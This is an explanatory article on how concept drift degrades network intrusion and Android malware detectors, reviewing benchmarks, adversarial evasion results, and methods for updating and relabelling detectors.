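In 2014–2015, none of the 11 detectors did noticeably better than guessing. Seven scored 35% or less, which means they usually ranked normal events as more anomalous than attacks. Moving the threshold can't fix this because it doesn't change the ranking.

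The small language model, which hides some features of each event and measures how badly it predicts them, declined suddenly. On the full data, it scored between 82% and 86% in each of the training years and between 87% and 91% in each of the next three. Its score then fell to 24% in 2014 and recovered only to 39% in 2015. Yearly checks until 2013 would have given an operator no reason to expect this drop.

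The autoencoder's apparent earlier failure was mostly due to how the researchers encoded the data. They had sorted three measurements, such as connection length, into bins. With the original values, it scored 86.8% instead of 44.1% for 2011–2013, but only 30.8% instead of 20.0% for 2014–2015.

Newer training data did not prevent the sharp drop either. When Dragoi and colleagues trained the language model on 2006–2007 alone, it scored 94% on traffic from 2013 and 29% on traffic from 2014. Adding data from 2008–2010 reduced these scores to 82% and 21%. The added years were closer in time to the test traffic, but evidently didn't resemble it more closely in the features that affect detection.

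Dragoi and colleagues measured the distances between the yearly data sets and found that both normal traffic and attacks had changed. In 2014–2015, normal traffic was far from the normal traffic of the training years, while attacks were close to that earlier normal traffic. The detectors therefore tended to flag the new normal traffic and miss the new attacks. One likely cause is the growth in traffic from DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, from 4% of the total in 2013 to 37% in 2014.

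Supervised detectors also failed. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 99.8% in the training years, 98.6% in 2011–2013 and 38.7% in 2014–2015. Training on labelled attacks from 2006–2010 made the detector much better for several years, but it still failed when the data later changed.

The data set may exaggerate how suddenly normal behaviour changes. Its normal traffic came from one machine, which ran a mail server and a DNS service for a single domain. A change in how people used that machine could account for much of the collapse. A large company's traffic comes from thousands of machines, so a change on one of them would matter less. Attacks also make up an unusually high share of the data, 89.5%, because nearly every connection to a honeypot counts as malicious.

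### Android apps from 2013 to 2025

Two recent benchmarks extend the tests on Android malware to 2025. *LAMDA* (2025) contains more than a million apps but records only static features, which a detector can extract without running the app. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers 858,859 apps and records three kinds of features for each. Its static features include requested permissions and web addresses in the code. Its dynamic features record what the app does when it runs in a test environment, and its graph features show which of the app's functions call each other.

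Kamol and colleagues trained supervised detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from 2014, 2016–2017 and 2018–2025. They left out 2015 because their source had too few usable apps from that year. The table gives average scores for two detectors that used static features.

| Detector | Measure | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | F1 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
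| LightGBM (decision trees) | ROC-AUC | 98.4% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Support vector machine | F1 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Support vector machine | ROC-AUC | 97.1% | 73.9% | 79.8% |

Most of the loss came within three or four years. In 2018–2025, both detectors still ranked malicious apps above harmless ones most of the time (ROC-AUC of about 80% or more), so a better threshold might have recovered part of the lost F1. Scores also varied widely within each period; for example, LightGBM's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.24 in 2018–2025.

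Combining feature types raised LightGBM's average F1 for 2018–2025 from 0.36 to 0.48, but did not raise it for 2016–2017. These figures use the combination that did best in each period, which an operator could not have identified in 2013.

The later F1 scores reflect both the detectors' ageing and changes in the share of malware. Malware made up 32% of the apps from 2014, 55% of those from 2022 and about 1% of those from 2024. A detector that always caught 80% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless apps would have an F1 of about 0.84 in 2014, 0.87 in 2022 and 0.24 in 2024.

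| Year | Malicious apps | Harmless apps | F1 with the same error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 37,061 | 77,108 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 44,133 | 36,649 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 760 | 54,869 | 0.30 |

Changes in the share of malware cannot explain the first drop, because malware made up 44% of the apps from 2016 and 29% of those from 2017, the first above the 2014 share and the second below it. Such changes may explain much of the low F1 in 2024 and 2025. The benchmark puts its apps in time order, but its share of malware varies, which breaks the third *TESSERACT* rule.

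Kamol and colleagues also compared each year's apps with those from 2013, treating harmless and malicious apps separately. For each feature, they calculated the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, and then averaged the results. Harmless apps changed more than malicious ones, especially in the graph features. The researchers suggest this was due to changes in system functions, frameworks and programming practices. If so, much of the drift came from ordinary software development rather than attempts to evade detectors.

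This would be the more damaging kind of change for an anomaly detector. But the benchmark tested only supervised detectors, and an average over single features can miss changes that matter. For example, the dowgin malware family had 11,824 apps in the 2014 data and only 32 in the 2017 data. The two years could have similar averages for each permission and still contain very different malware. The list of static features also came only from the 2013 apps, so permissions and functions that appeared later don't count as drift.

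Disagreement between detectors can reveal drift without labels. Kamol and colleagues trained one detector on each of the three kinds of features and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa fell from 0.77 in 2014 to below zero in 2024. In 2024–2025, the detector using dynamic features disagreed with the other two on about 30% of apps. However, disagreement does not show which detector is wrong. Even monthly retraining on newly labelled apps recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

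### Does an ageing detector become easier to fool?

The tests above used recorded apps and traffic unaltered. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), from Birzeit University and the University of Central Florida, also altered its recorded data to test whether old detectors are easier to evade than new ones. It used KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps from 2008 to 2020, with 78,137 apps recorded on real phones and 63,991 on emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone.

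The study tested seven supervised detectors: two based on decision trees, one that compares each app with its nearest neighbours, and four neural networks. They used either 166 static features or 288 dynamic features. Each static feature records whether an app declares a certain permission or type of request, while the dynamic features count the app's calls to the operating system.

The simulated attacker doesn't see the target detector, so it trains a substitute, a logistic regression, on the same training data. It looks for small changes to apps that would make the substitute misclassify them, then tries the altered apps on the target. The main attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), finds the features that most affect the substitute's error and changes a few of them in one step. After rounding to valid values, it changed between four and five static features per app on average.

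A second method, SPSA, estimates useful changes from random trials. Rounding removed all of its changes to static features and most of its changes to dynamic ones, so SPSA never succeeded. The study rightly does not count this failure as evidence that the detectors were robust.

The researchers compared three protocols:

- In same-year testing, the detector trains on one part of a year's apps and faces another part of the same year.
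- In cross-year testing, it trains on one year and faces other years without any update.
- In expanding-window testing, it trains on all data up to a given year and faces later years.

The table gives the results for FGSM. The last column shows how much lower accuracy on altered apps was than in same-year testing.

| Data | Training | Accuracy, unaltered apps | Accuracy, altered apps | Correct decisions overturned | Loss from same-year result |
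|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, static | One year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% | 10.5 points |
| Emulator, static | All years so far | 82.7% | 56.3% | 25.6% | 3.6 points |
| Phone, static | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% | 9.6 points |
| Phone, static | All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% | 1.4 points |
| Emulator, dynamic | One year | 74.3% | 72.8% | 0.3% | 18.0 points |
| Emulator, dynamic | All years so far | 60.5% | 57.2% | 3.1% | 22.7 points |
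| Phone, dynamic | One year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.2% | 16.9 points |
| Phone, dynamic | All years so far | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.6% | 18.7 points |

Same-year testing gave the best results on altered apps. Training on all accumulated data recovered most of the loss with static features but made results worse with dynamic features, even on unaltered apps. The study suggests that old samples can make it harder for a detector to adapt to recent behaviour.

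Only part of the gain with static features came from having more data. On phones, a detector trained on the accumulated data, cut to the size of a single year, lost 3.6 points, compared with 9.6 for a detector trained on one year. Training on the three most recent years gave a loss of 6.8 points and the highest share of overturned decisions, 27.8%. Including a spread of older years therefore seems to have helped against altered apps, at least for static features.

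Accuracy on altered apps fell as the gap between training and testing grew. The rank correlation between the gap and the loss ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, where 1 would mean that a longer gap always came with a larger loss. But this loss includes mistakes the detector would make even without an attack. Suppose a detector's accuracy on unaltered apps falls from 95% to 75% as it ages, and an attack always overturns a fifth of its correct decisions. Accuracy on altered apps then falls from 76% to 60%, even though the attack is no more effective.

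The share of correct decisions that an attack overturns is a better measure of whether age makes detectors more vulnerable. For detectors trained on one year of static features, the study divided this share in tests on apps from other years by the share in tests on apps from the same year. The median ratio was 1.015 on emulator data and 0.999 on phone data. Age therefore typically reduced accuracy on unaltered apps without making the remaining correct decisions easier to overturn. The exceptions were mostly detectors trained on static features from the earliest years, against which attacks succeeded more often on later apps. The researchers suggest that drift moves some apps closer to the detector's decision boundary, so that a small change is enough to move them across it, but they did not test this.

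For detectors trained on all accumulated static data, the median ratio was 1.8 on emulators and 1.3 on phones. These detectors classified more altered apps correctly overall, but their correct decisions were easier to overturn on later apps than on apps from the last training year. According to the study's text, this kind of retraining reduces attack success compared with cross-year testing, but attack success is higher in all four comparisons in its summary figures.

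Those summary figures need some caution because they combine many detectors and pairs of years rather than describing any single detector. If an attack overturned 22.2% of the correct decisions of a detector with 80.7% accuracy, at least 62.8% of its decisions would still be correct, but the table gives 49.8%. Differences of a few points between rows are therefore weak evidence.

The tiny success rates for dynamic features are also weak evidence of robustness. The attack could change each count by at most one, which hardly matters if an app makes thousands of calls. The researchers altered lists of features, not working apps, so some altered lists may describe apps that would not install or run. A real attacker could also try many versions against the target itself. The researchers describe their results as associations and do not claim that drift causes vulnerability.

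### Attackers in archived data

Archived data can make a new decision rule look far too good, as with the €80 threshold in the earlier card fraud example. The attackers in the archives could not probe the tested model and change their attacks to exploit its weak points. The intruders who attacked Kyoto's honeypots in 2014, for example, were not responding to the detectors that Dragoi and colleagues tested on their attacks years later. Malware developers did respond to the scanners of their day, some of which may have resembled the detectors in these studies.

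The 2026 study of altered apps adds a single response from the attacker. The attacker makes no further changes after that, and later detectors do not train on the altered apps. According to the study, the alterations do not create drift in its data set. The study measures how well a detector of a given age withstands one prepared attack, but does not measure how long it would stay accurate against an attacker who keeps trying.

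Pendlebury et al. and Kamol et al. both labelled an app malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and harmless if none did. They left out apps with one to three flags, which are probably among the hardest to classify. Malware that evaded every product was labelled harmless, so the most successful attackers are the hardest to identify in these archives, and a detector that caught their malware would be scored as raising a false alarm.

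Pendlebury and colleagues describe attacks on machine learning as an artificially induced, worst-case form of concept drift. A detector that few attackers encounter may lose accuracy about as fast as it does in tests on archived data. But attackers have a reason to study a widely used detector, so it may fail much sooner.

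## How can detectors trained only on normal data be updated?

Continuous updating feeds recent data to a detector at every event or on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed. Triggered updating changes the detector only when a drift monitor raises an alarm. Li, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling*, call these passive and active adaptation.

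Continuous updating can follow drift too slow for a monitor to detect, but it gives attackers constant influence over what the detector learns. Triggered updating prevents attackers from influencing what the detector learns between alarms, but they may be able to trigger or suppress an alarm. In both cases, the operator has to decide which recent events are normal and can't do so from the detector's scores alone.

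### MemStream: keeping what the detector accepts

MemStream (Bhatia et al., 2021) updates continuously. An autoencoder trained on early normal data compresses each event into a short list of numbers, and a fixed-size memory stores the compressed versions of recent events. An event's score depends on its distance from the nearest entries in the memory. If the score is below a threshold, the event replaces the oldest entry. The method therefore assumes that the early data are clean and that low-scoring events are normal.

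Sankararaman and colleagues proved that discarding apparent anomalies can fail when the detector's buffer keeps growing. A fixed-size memory can recover from a jump, but slowly. In the earlier example, where the mean jumps from 0 to 6, a memory of 1,000 values would need roughly 80,000 events to catch up, and the detector would flag nearly all of them.

Zhu, Cai and colleagues tested MemStream as a baseline in *Catching Every Ripple* (2026). Its ROC-AUC was 98.8% on NSL-KDD, an old collection of network attacks. On sensor recordings of flying insects, where temperature changes cause the drift, MemStream scored 75.3% when the temperature changed abruptly but only 34.8% when it changed incrementally. The low score could mean that MemStream's memory had stopped accepting normal events, but Zhu and colleagues did not trace the cause.

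An attacker could send events that score just under the threshold, so that each one enters the memory and allows a slightly stranger one to pass. Bhatia and colleagues anticipated that anomalies might get into the memory, which they call memory poisoning. MemStream compares each event with several stored neighbours, so one anomalous entry isn't enough to make a similar attack look normal. In principle, an attacker could get round this by sending a few similar events at each step, as in the earlier example with DBSCAN.

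### OWAD: testing for a shift and asking an analyst

*Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents OWAD (Open-World Anomaly Detection), an addition to existing neural-network detectors. OWAD compares an old sample, already confirmed as normal, with a new sample that may contain attacks. It updates the detector only after a statistical test finds a shift and an analyst has checked some of the new data.

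OWAD first converts raw scores into ranks, because some detectors give almost every event a normality score between 0.90 and 0.99, which hides differences between the old and new samples. After the conversion, an event with a value of 0.8 looked more normal than 80% of the old normal events. OWAD sorts the values from each sample into five bins and measures the difference between the two histograms. It then pools the samples and splits them at random 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a difference as large as the original one, it reports a shift. When Han and colleagues ran the same test on unconverted scores, it missed a real shift in both network traffic and computer logs.

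OWAD limits the labelling by searching for a mixture of old and new events that reproduces the new histogram, with a penalty for each old event it drops and each new event it adds. Analysts check only the new events in this mixture and remove any attacks. The dropped old events show which behaviour has disappeared.

The detector then trains on the approved mixture. Ordinary retraining on new data can erase what a neural network learned before, so OWAD minimises

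L + λ Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ* − θᵢ)².

L is the detector's usual training loss, and θᵢ and θᵢ* are a parameter's old and new values. Ωᵢ measures how much the parameter affects the detector's output on old events, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Old events that OWAD dropped contribute little to Ωᵢ, so the detector can forget them while keeping what it learned from the rest.

Han and colleagues tested OWAD on the Kyoto network traffic, 214 days of logs from a supercomputer, and 58 days of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The table shows results on the supercomputer logs after one update in the first test period. Each method that updated could use labels for at most 30% of the new data. UNLEARN is an earlier method for updating anomaly detectors. Transcendent, which Han and colleagues adapted, is a drift monitor for supervised detectors.

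| Method | False alarms, period 1 | False alarms, period 3 | Missed anomalies, period 3 | F1, period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 6,585 | 39 | 0.42 |
| Retraining on old and new data | 2,238 | 6,213 | 28 | 0.43 |
| UNLEARN | 3,350 | 7,369 | 26 | 0.39 |
| Transcendent | 1,508 | 3,237 | 106 | 0.58 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 2,519 | 35 | 0.65 |

Nearly all of OWAD's gain came from fewer false alarms. On the Kyoto traffic, OWAD raised ROC-AUC by about 9 percentage points to 88% for 2011, and by about 22 points to 75% for 2013.

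The results for later periods are stronger evidence than those for the first. For the first period, the researchers randomly split the data in half, updated the detector on one half and tested it on the other, so it had already learned from events that happened after some of the test events. The paper also gives two F1 scores for OWAD on that period's logs, 0.82 and 0.89, and only 0.82 matches the reported error counts.

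On the logs, a detector updated in period 1 did better in period 3 than one updated in period 2, with an F1 of about 0.65 compared with less than 0.45. Han and colleagues suggest that the shift had grown by period 2 and was harder to repair.

OWAD was also tested on a Chinese power company's logs over 18 weeks. On one device, a system update had changed the order in which services started, and false alarms rose from 68 in week 1 to 3,071 in week 9. In week 18, the original detector raised 3,103 false alarms, while a detector updated in week 9 raised 98. On another device, where the number of users had changed, updating the detector cut false alarms in week 18 from 1,678 to 154. An operator took half an hour to check about 200 selected log entries for one device. Nobody knew which attacks, if any, the logs contained, so the trial can't show whether the updated detectors missed more attacks.

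Han and colleagues left attacks on OWAD, and errors in the analysts' labels, to future work. An attacker who changes the data slowly should have less influence over a detector updated with OWAD than over a running mean, because the detector learns only from events that analysts have approved. But an analyst could reasonably approve events that are harmless on their own, like the junk traffic in the Abilene experiments. The approved sample then becomes the baseline for the next test, so small changes could add up over several rounds. An attacker could also trigger the test repeatedly to waste the analysts' time.

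### DyMETER: adjusting the detector to each event

METER and its successor DyMETER temporarily change the detector's parameters when an unfamiliar event arrives. DyMETER's basic detector is an autoencoder trained on the first 20% of the stream. A small classifier learns from the autoencoder's results, using events with low reconstruction error as examples of normal data and events with high error as examples of anomalies. For each new event, the classifier estimates how much evidence there is that it is normal and how much that it is anomalous. If there is little evidence for either, DyMETER treats the high uncertainty as a sign of drift.

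When uncertainty exceeds a cutoff, a hypernetwork (a neural network that produces parameters for another network) uses the event to calculate a change to the autoencoder's parameters. The adjusted autoencoder then reconstructs the event. The adjustment applies only to that event, so it requires no retraining.

METER used a fixed threshold. DyMETER calculates its threshold from the scores of the last 64 events that it accepted as normal, and moves it further if uncertain events have scores near the boundary. It also fine-tunes the whole system when uncertainty has built up over many events or too much time has passed since the last update.

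Zhu and colleagues compared DyMETER with 18 other methods on 23 data sets. The table gives ROC-AUC for six of them.

| Data | MemStream | METER | DyMETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD network attacks | 98.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| KDD Cup 99 network attacks | 97.9% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Supercomputer logs | 69.4% | 89.5% | 90.6% |
| Insects, abrupt drift | 75.3% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Insects, incremental drift | 34.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% |
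| Insects, incremental and gradual drift | 72.8% | 71.2% | 75.6% |

DyMETER did not score highest on every data set. MStream, which the FITNESS experiments also included, scored 78.8% on the last of these data sets. ARCUS, which keeps a pool of models for different conditions, did better than DyMETER on two synthetic streams with gradual drift.

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) reports an independent test of METER on six data sets, where its ROC-AUC ranged from 54% to 85%. Four of the six contained single series of readings, which give METER few relations between features to learn from. Still, the high scores in its developers' tests may not carry over to other data.

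Fine-tuning barely improved DyMETER's detection in one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments. They divided the insect data with abrupt drift into five consecutive parts and trained DyMETER on the first. Averaged over all five, ROC-AUC was 79.5% without further training and 79.6% with fine-tuning on each new part. If this held on security data, an operator could switch fine-tuning off. Attackers would then lose their main way to poison the system, because DyMETER's adjustment for one event does not affect the parameters it uses for the next.

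However, an adjustment that helps the autoencoder reconstruct new normal behaviour might also help it reconstruct an attack. DyMETER's scoring formula adds to this risk. If R is the reconstruction error, U the uncertainty and r a reference error, the score is

R × exp(λU(r − R)).

The formula lowers the score of an uncertain event with a large error, since the event may be normal behaviour that the detector hasn't seen before. Zhu and colleagues set λ to 0.6. With U = 0.5 and r = 1, an error of 2 gives a score of 1.48, but an error of 10 gives only 0.67. An extreme attack could therefore look less anomalous than a mild one. Zhu and colleagues did not observe this problem, and such large errors may be impossible if the operator limits every feature to a narrow range.

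A separate problem is that the moving threshold can drift too low. Zhu and colleagues argue that setting it from recent accepted scores limits the false positive rate, but those scores leave out every normal event that the detector wrongly flagged. Suppose the threshold starts at the 95th percentile of normal scores. After the window refreshes once, the threshold would be the 95th percentile of the accepted scores, which is only about the 90th percentile of all normal scores. If nothing else moved it, the threshold would fall to about the 57th percentile after ten refreshes, and the detector would flag about 43% of normal events. DyMETER's correction for uncertain events can raise the threshold again, but it isn't designed to undo this effect. The main results use ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so they don't show how serious the problem is.

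The same correction could help an attacker, because it can leave the final threshold above the chosen percentile of the accepted scores. Events that score between that percentile and the threshold then enter the window. With 64 scores and the 95th percentile, four such events are enough to raise the next estimate. An attacker might also send unfamiliar events to make DyMETER report drift. DyMETER then empties the window, and the attacker can help refill it. Zhu and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to the training data and by using less of it, but they did not test it against an attacker.

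### AnDri: switching normal patterns on and off

Park and colleagues propose AnDri, a method for time series in which different kinds of behaviour are normal at different times. Heavy summer rain in the Canadian town of Wabush, for example, is rare over a whole year but common for a few weeks. A method that judges normality by overall frequency would flag it every summer.

AnDri divides the series into short overlapping segments and groups similar ones, merging groups only if they are close together in time. This lets a short-lived pattern form its own group before more common patterns absorb it. AnDri discards groups that contain less than 1% of the data, assuming they are anomalies. The average of each remaining group becomes a normal pattern. The initial data can contain some anomalies, as long as they don't repeat often enough to form a group of their own.

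Each pattern has a distance limit τ, the mean distance of its segments from the pattern plus three standard deviations. A new segment at distance d gets a membership of 1 if d is at most τ, and e^(−η(d − τ)) otherwise, where η controls how quickly membership falls. AnDri averages these memberships over a recent window. The pattern is active if the average reaches a minimum learned from the training data.

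A segment's anomaly score is its distance to the nearest active pattern. If no pattern is active, AnDri looks for a new group among the recent segments. A large enough group that differs from all known patterns becomes a new normal pattern, and AnDri treats its arrival as drift. If it finds no such group, the segment gets the maximum score. Inactive patterns stay in the model, so AnDri doesn't have to relearn summer rain each year.

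Park and colleagues compared AnDri with six other methods that process data as it arrives. They calculated each method's F1 score at its best possible threshold, which an operator could find only afterwards.

| Data | ROC-AUC, AnDri | ROC-AUC, best other method | F1, AnDri | F1, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian rainfall | 88% | 84% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Californian road traffic | 82% | 75% | 0.38 | 0.31 |
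| Cloud servers and traffic (NAB) | 77% | 64% | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Air temperature | 96% | 75% | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Company servers, many features | 89% | 91% | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Simulated machinery, many features | 69% | 69% | 0.24 | 0.34 |

AnDri did best on single series. It treats each feature separately, so it can miss anomalies that appear only in the relations between features. Its grouping by time seems to matter a great deal. In the version that analyses a complete series at once, replacing this grouping with ordinary hierarchical clustering reduced ROC-AUC on the road traffic data from 86% to 53%.

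AnDri's patterns stay fixed once learned, so an attacker can't gradually shift one towards an exploit. But an attacker who controls a sensor could repeat a false reading until the old patterns become inactive and AnDri groups the false readings into a new pattern. By repeating this with readings slightly closer to the exploit each time, the attacker could reach it in steps. Because inactive patterns stay in the model, the attacker could also introduce a pattern, stop for months, and then repeat it until it becomes active again. Park and colleagues' experiments don't include such an attacker.

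### Errors during a transition

Detectors are most likely to confuse drift with anomalies while normal behaviour is changing from one pattern to another. Park and colleagues point out that segments from this period mix old and new patterns and may resemble neither. For example, when someone who is standing starts to run, part of their heart recording fits neither activity. A detector can easily miss an irregular heartbeat in that part, or raise a false alarm about the transition itself. Detectors can also mistake a recurring anomaly for the start of a new normal pattern.

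AnDri can also raise false alarms when the data changes from one pattern to another. In one of Park and colleagues' worked examples, the third segment of a series belongs to a known pattern that is still inactive. AnDri gives the segment a high score because it compares it only with the active pattern, and the correct pattern becomes active about two segments later. The eleventh segment belongs to a pattern that AnDri has never seen, and it also gets a high score because the new pattern doesn't become active until the twelfth. Waiting for one more segment before reporting removes both false alarms, but it also delays the report of a real attack by one segment.

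The other designs would probably make different mistakes. MemStream may accept mixed events that still resemble the old behaviour and reject the first purely new ones. If OWAD takes its new sample halfway through a change, its search will keep old events that are about to disappear. DyMETER's uncertainty rises during a change, which lowers the scores of badly reconstructed events. This should reduce false alarms, but it would also lower the score of an attack that arrives then.

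Li and colleagues' autoencoder ensemble combines continuous and triggered updating. Several autoencoders are first trained on 2,000 normal samples. Each then retrains regularly on a different length of recent data, so some adapt quickly to changes while others are steadier. An autoencoder votes to flag an event if its loss is more than one standard deviation above the recent mean. If losses followed a bell curve, each autoencoder would vote to flag about 16% of events, so the false positive rate depends heavily on how many votes the ensemble requires.

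Each autoencoder also has a drift monitor that compares its recent losses with those from a reference period. If any monitor finds a moderate difference, it issues a warning and the ensemble starts saving new events. If enough monitors then find a larger difference, the ensemble discards all its autoencoders and trains new ones on the saved events. If this does not happen within a set time, the ensemble deletes the saved events and cancels the warning.

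Waiting for an alarm after the warning avoids replacing the models because of a brief disturbance. But during a gradual change, the saved events will include both old and new behaviour, and the new autoencoders will learn both as normal.

The ensemble doesn't remove suspected anomalies before its regular retraining. Li and colleagues expect most of the recent events to be normal because anomalies are rare. In principle, an attacker who supplies a steady share of the stream would influence every autoencoder, because they all learn from the same stream. Voting would then help little. A larger burst could set off the alarm and supply much of the data used to train the replacement autoencoders.

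Three of Li and colleagues' synthetic data sets show how hard it is, without labels, to keep a detector from learning to accept attacks as it updates. In these data sets, the normal and anomalous regions swap places when the drift occurs, so a detector does well only if it learns to accept what it previously flagged. An attacker can send many similar events to try to make the detector adapt in the same way.

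## Where do the labels for retraining supervised detectors come from?

Retraining a supervised detector on recent data requires labels for that data. Analysts can supply them, but slowly. The detector can also label new data itself with almost no human effort, but it may then learn to repeat its own mistakes.

### What labels cost

Retraining usually follows a cycle, often monthly. The detector classifies the new files, a selection rule picks some of them, analysts label those, and the operator retrains the detector on both the old and new labels. Choosing the files whose labels should improve the detector most is called active learning.

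Analysts have to choose which samples to label because they can't review them all. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day reach Google's app store and that an average company can review about 80 samples a day by hand. At those rates, analysts could label 0.8% of the apps. Labels also arrive late, and the operator keeps using the old detector in the meantime. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) reports that even automated analysis, which runs each file in an isolated environment, has long queues, and that human analysts are even scarcer.

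In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured what retraining could achieve if labels were freely available. They used about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021 and retrained a neural network every month on all labelled apps from the previous three months. Its F1 score stayed high for almost seven years, while the score of a network trained only once declined.

They also tested whether the detector needed new features. The number of distinct features in the apps grew from about 100,000 in the first three months to 3.6 million by the end of 2021. Yet a detector that kept its original list of 20,000 features did as well as one that chose a new list every month, even though only about 2,100 of the original features still appeared in recent apps. For this kind of detector, recent labels matter much more than new features.

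### Choosing which files to label

The simplest selection rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the files for which the detector's estimated probability of malware is closest to 50%. It works well if most errors lie near the decision boundary. But the probabilities for malware and benign must add up to 100%, so a file unlike anything in the training data can still get 99% for one of them. Uncertainty sampling would never send that file to an analyst. A drift monitor can find it by comparing it with the training data.

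Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, do this with distances. They train an autoencoder to compress samples so that those of the same class end up close together and those of different classes end up far apart. The centre of each class is the average of its compressed training samples. For class i, let mᵢ be the median distance of its training samples from the centre, and let MADᵢ be 1.4826 times the median amount by which those distances differ from mᵢ. The factor makes MADᵢ comparable to a standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve. A new sample at distance dᵢ from each centre gets the score

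A = the smallest value of |dᵢ − mᵢ| / MADᵢ over all classes i.

CADE reports drift if A, a sample's lowest score across the classes, exceeds 3.5. To score a sample against a class, CADE takes the difference between the sample's distance from the class centre and the class's median distance, then divides it by the class's median absolute deviation (MAD). Suppose one class has a median distance of 2 and a MAD of 0.5, and another has a median of 3 and a MAD of 1. A new sample that lies 5 from the first centre and 8 from the second scores 6 and 5, so A is 5 and the sample goes to an analyst. Using medians makes the rule less sensitive to a few unusual training samples. The rule probably suits malware families better than a broad class such as all harmless apps, which may have no typical centre.

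Transcendent, the method in *Transcending Transcend* (2020), uses conformal p-values. Bates and colleagues compared each new event with normal calibration data, whereas Transcendent compares each new file with calibration files from the class the detector assigned to it. The comparison uses a measure of how poorly a file fits that class. For a detector with a linear boundary, this could be how close the file lies to the boundary.

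Suppose the calibration set contains 19 malicious apps, and the detector classifies two new apps as malicious. Eleven of the 19 lie at least as close to the boundary as the first new app, so its p-value is (1 + 11) / (1 + 19) = 0.6. None lies as close as the second, so its p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. If the operator has set a threshold of 0.1 for this class, the detector's decision on the first app stands, and the second app goes to an analyst.

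Without drift, about 10% of malicious apps would have a p-value of 0.1 or less. A company that receives 10,000 apps a day and can check only 80 would need a threshold of about 0.008. The smallest possible p-value with n calibration apps is 1/(n + 1), so this threshold requires at least 124 calibration apps for each class. The original method, Transcend, was also slow to compute, and *Transcending Transcend* introduces faster versions that perform as well or better.

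How informative a p-value is depends on the measure used to compute it. If the measure is closeness to the boundary, a strange file far out on the malicious side looks like an excellent fit. CADE would flag that file because it is far from both centres. But CADE's autoencoder is separate from the detector, so, as *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) points out, it can fail to capture patterns the detector relies on and miss drift that affects only the detector. An attacker can also try to keep an attack's score within either monitor's limits.

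### What active learning has achieved

In 2023, Yizheng Chen, Zhoujie Ding and David Wagner published an active-learning method for detecting Android malware. Their hierarchical contrastive classifier (HCC) is a neural network that learns to distinguish malicious apps from harmless ones and malware families from each other. Alam and colleagues credit this work with reducing the labelling effort by up to a factor of eight.

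They then compared HCC with XGBoost, giving each method 50 new labels a month. The test apps date from July 2020 to December 2021 in one data set and from July 2013 to December 2018 in the other.

| Method, 50 labels a month | False positive rate, 2020–2021 | Malware missed, 2020–2021 | False positive rate, 2013–2018 | Malware missed, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, random apps | 0.57% | 47.7% | 0.98% | 24.2% |
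| XGBoost, most uncertain apps | 0.14% | 29.0% | 0.36% | 15.8% |
| HCC | 0.57% | 40.3% | 0.56% | 17.2% |

Labelling the most uncertain apps instead of random ones reduced both kinds of error on both data sets, with the same number of labels. One reason may be that malware made up only about 4% of the 2020–2021 apps, so 50 random apps would contain about two malicious ones. XGBoost with plain uncertainty sampling also did better than HCC, a more elaborate method designed for this task.

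Fifty labels are less than a day's work for a company that can review 80 samples a day. More labels help, but with diminishing returns. McFadden and colleagues tested a neural network with different monthly labelling budgets, again choosing the apps with the most uncertain predictions. The table gives the area under time for F1.

| Labels a month | Apps from 2022–2023 | Apps from 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|
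| 0 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 400 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The first 50 labels produced about two thirds of the total gain on the newer apps and almost nine tenths on the older ones. Even with 400 labels a month, the detector's scores were well below those from random splits.

### When a detector labels its own data

A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns to new data and the operator then treats as correct in training. Pseudo-labels require no manual labelling and are available immediately, but some are wrong.

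Pseudo-labels, which the detector itself assigns to new data, help most when it is already right about most examples of each new kind of behaviour. Suppose a new malware family of 100 nearly identical apps appears, and the detector classifies 90 as malicious and ten as harmless. Retraining on these labels will probably correct the ten errors. If the detector had classified only ten as malicious, retraining would probably teach it to accept the entire family. It would also become more confident, so the wrong labels would be harder to filter out later. This is called self-poisoning, and it can happen without an attacker.

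Chen and colleagues measured how much pseudo-labels hurt DroidEvolver, a malware detector made of five linear models. The models vote on each new app, and the detector uses the result as a pseudo-label to update the models that have aged. On apps from 2015 and 2016, its F1 was about 0.6 to 0.7 with pseudo-labels and over 0.8 with true labels. The researchers found signs of self-poisoning in the first month of testing.

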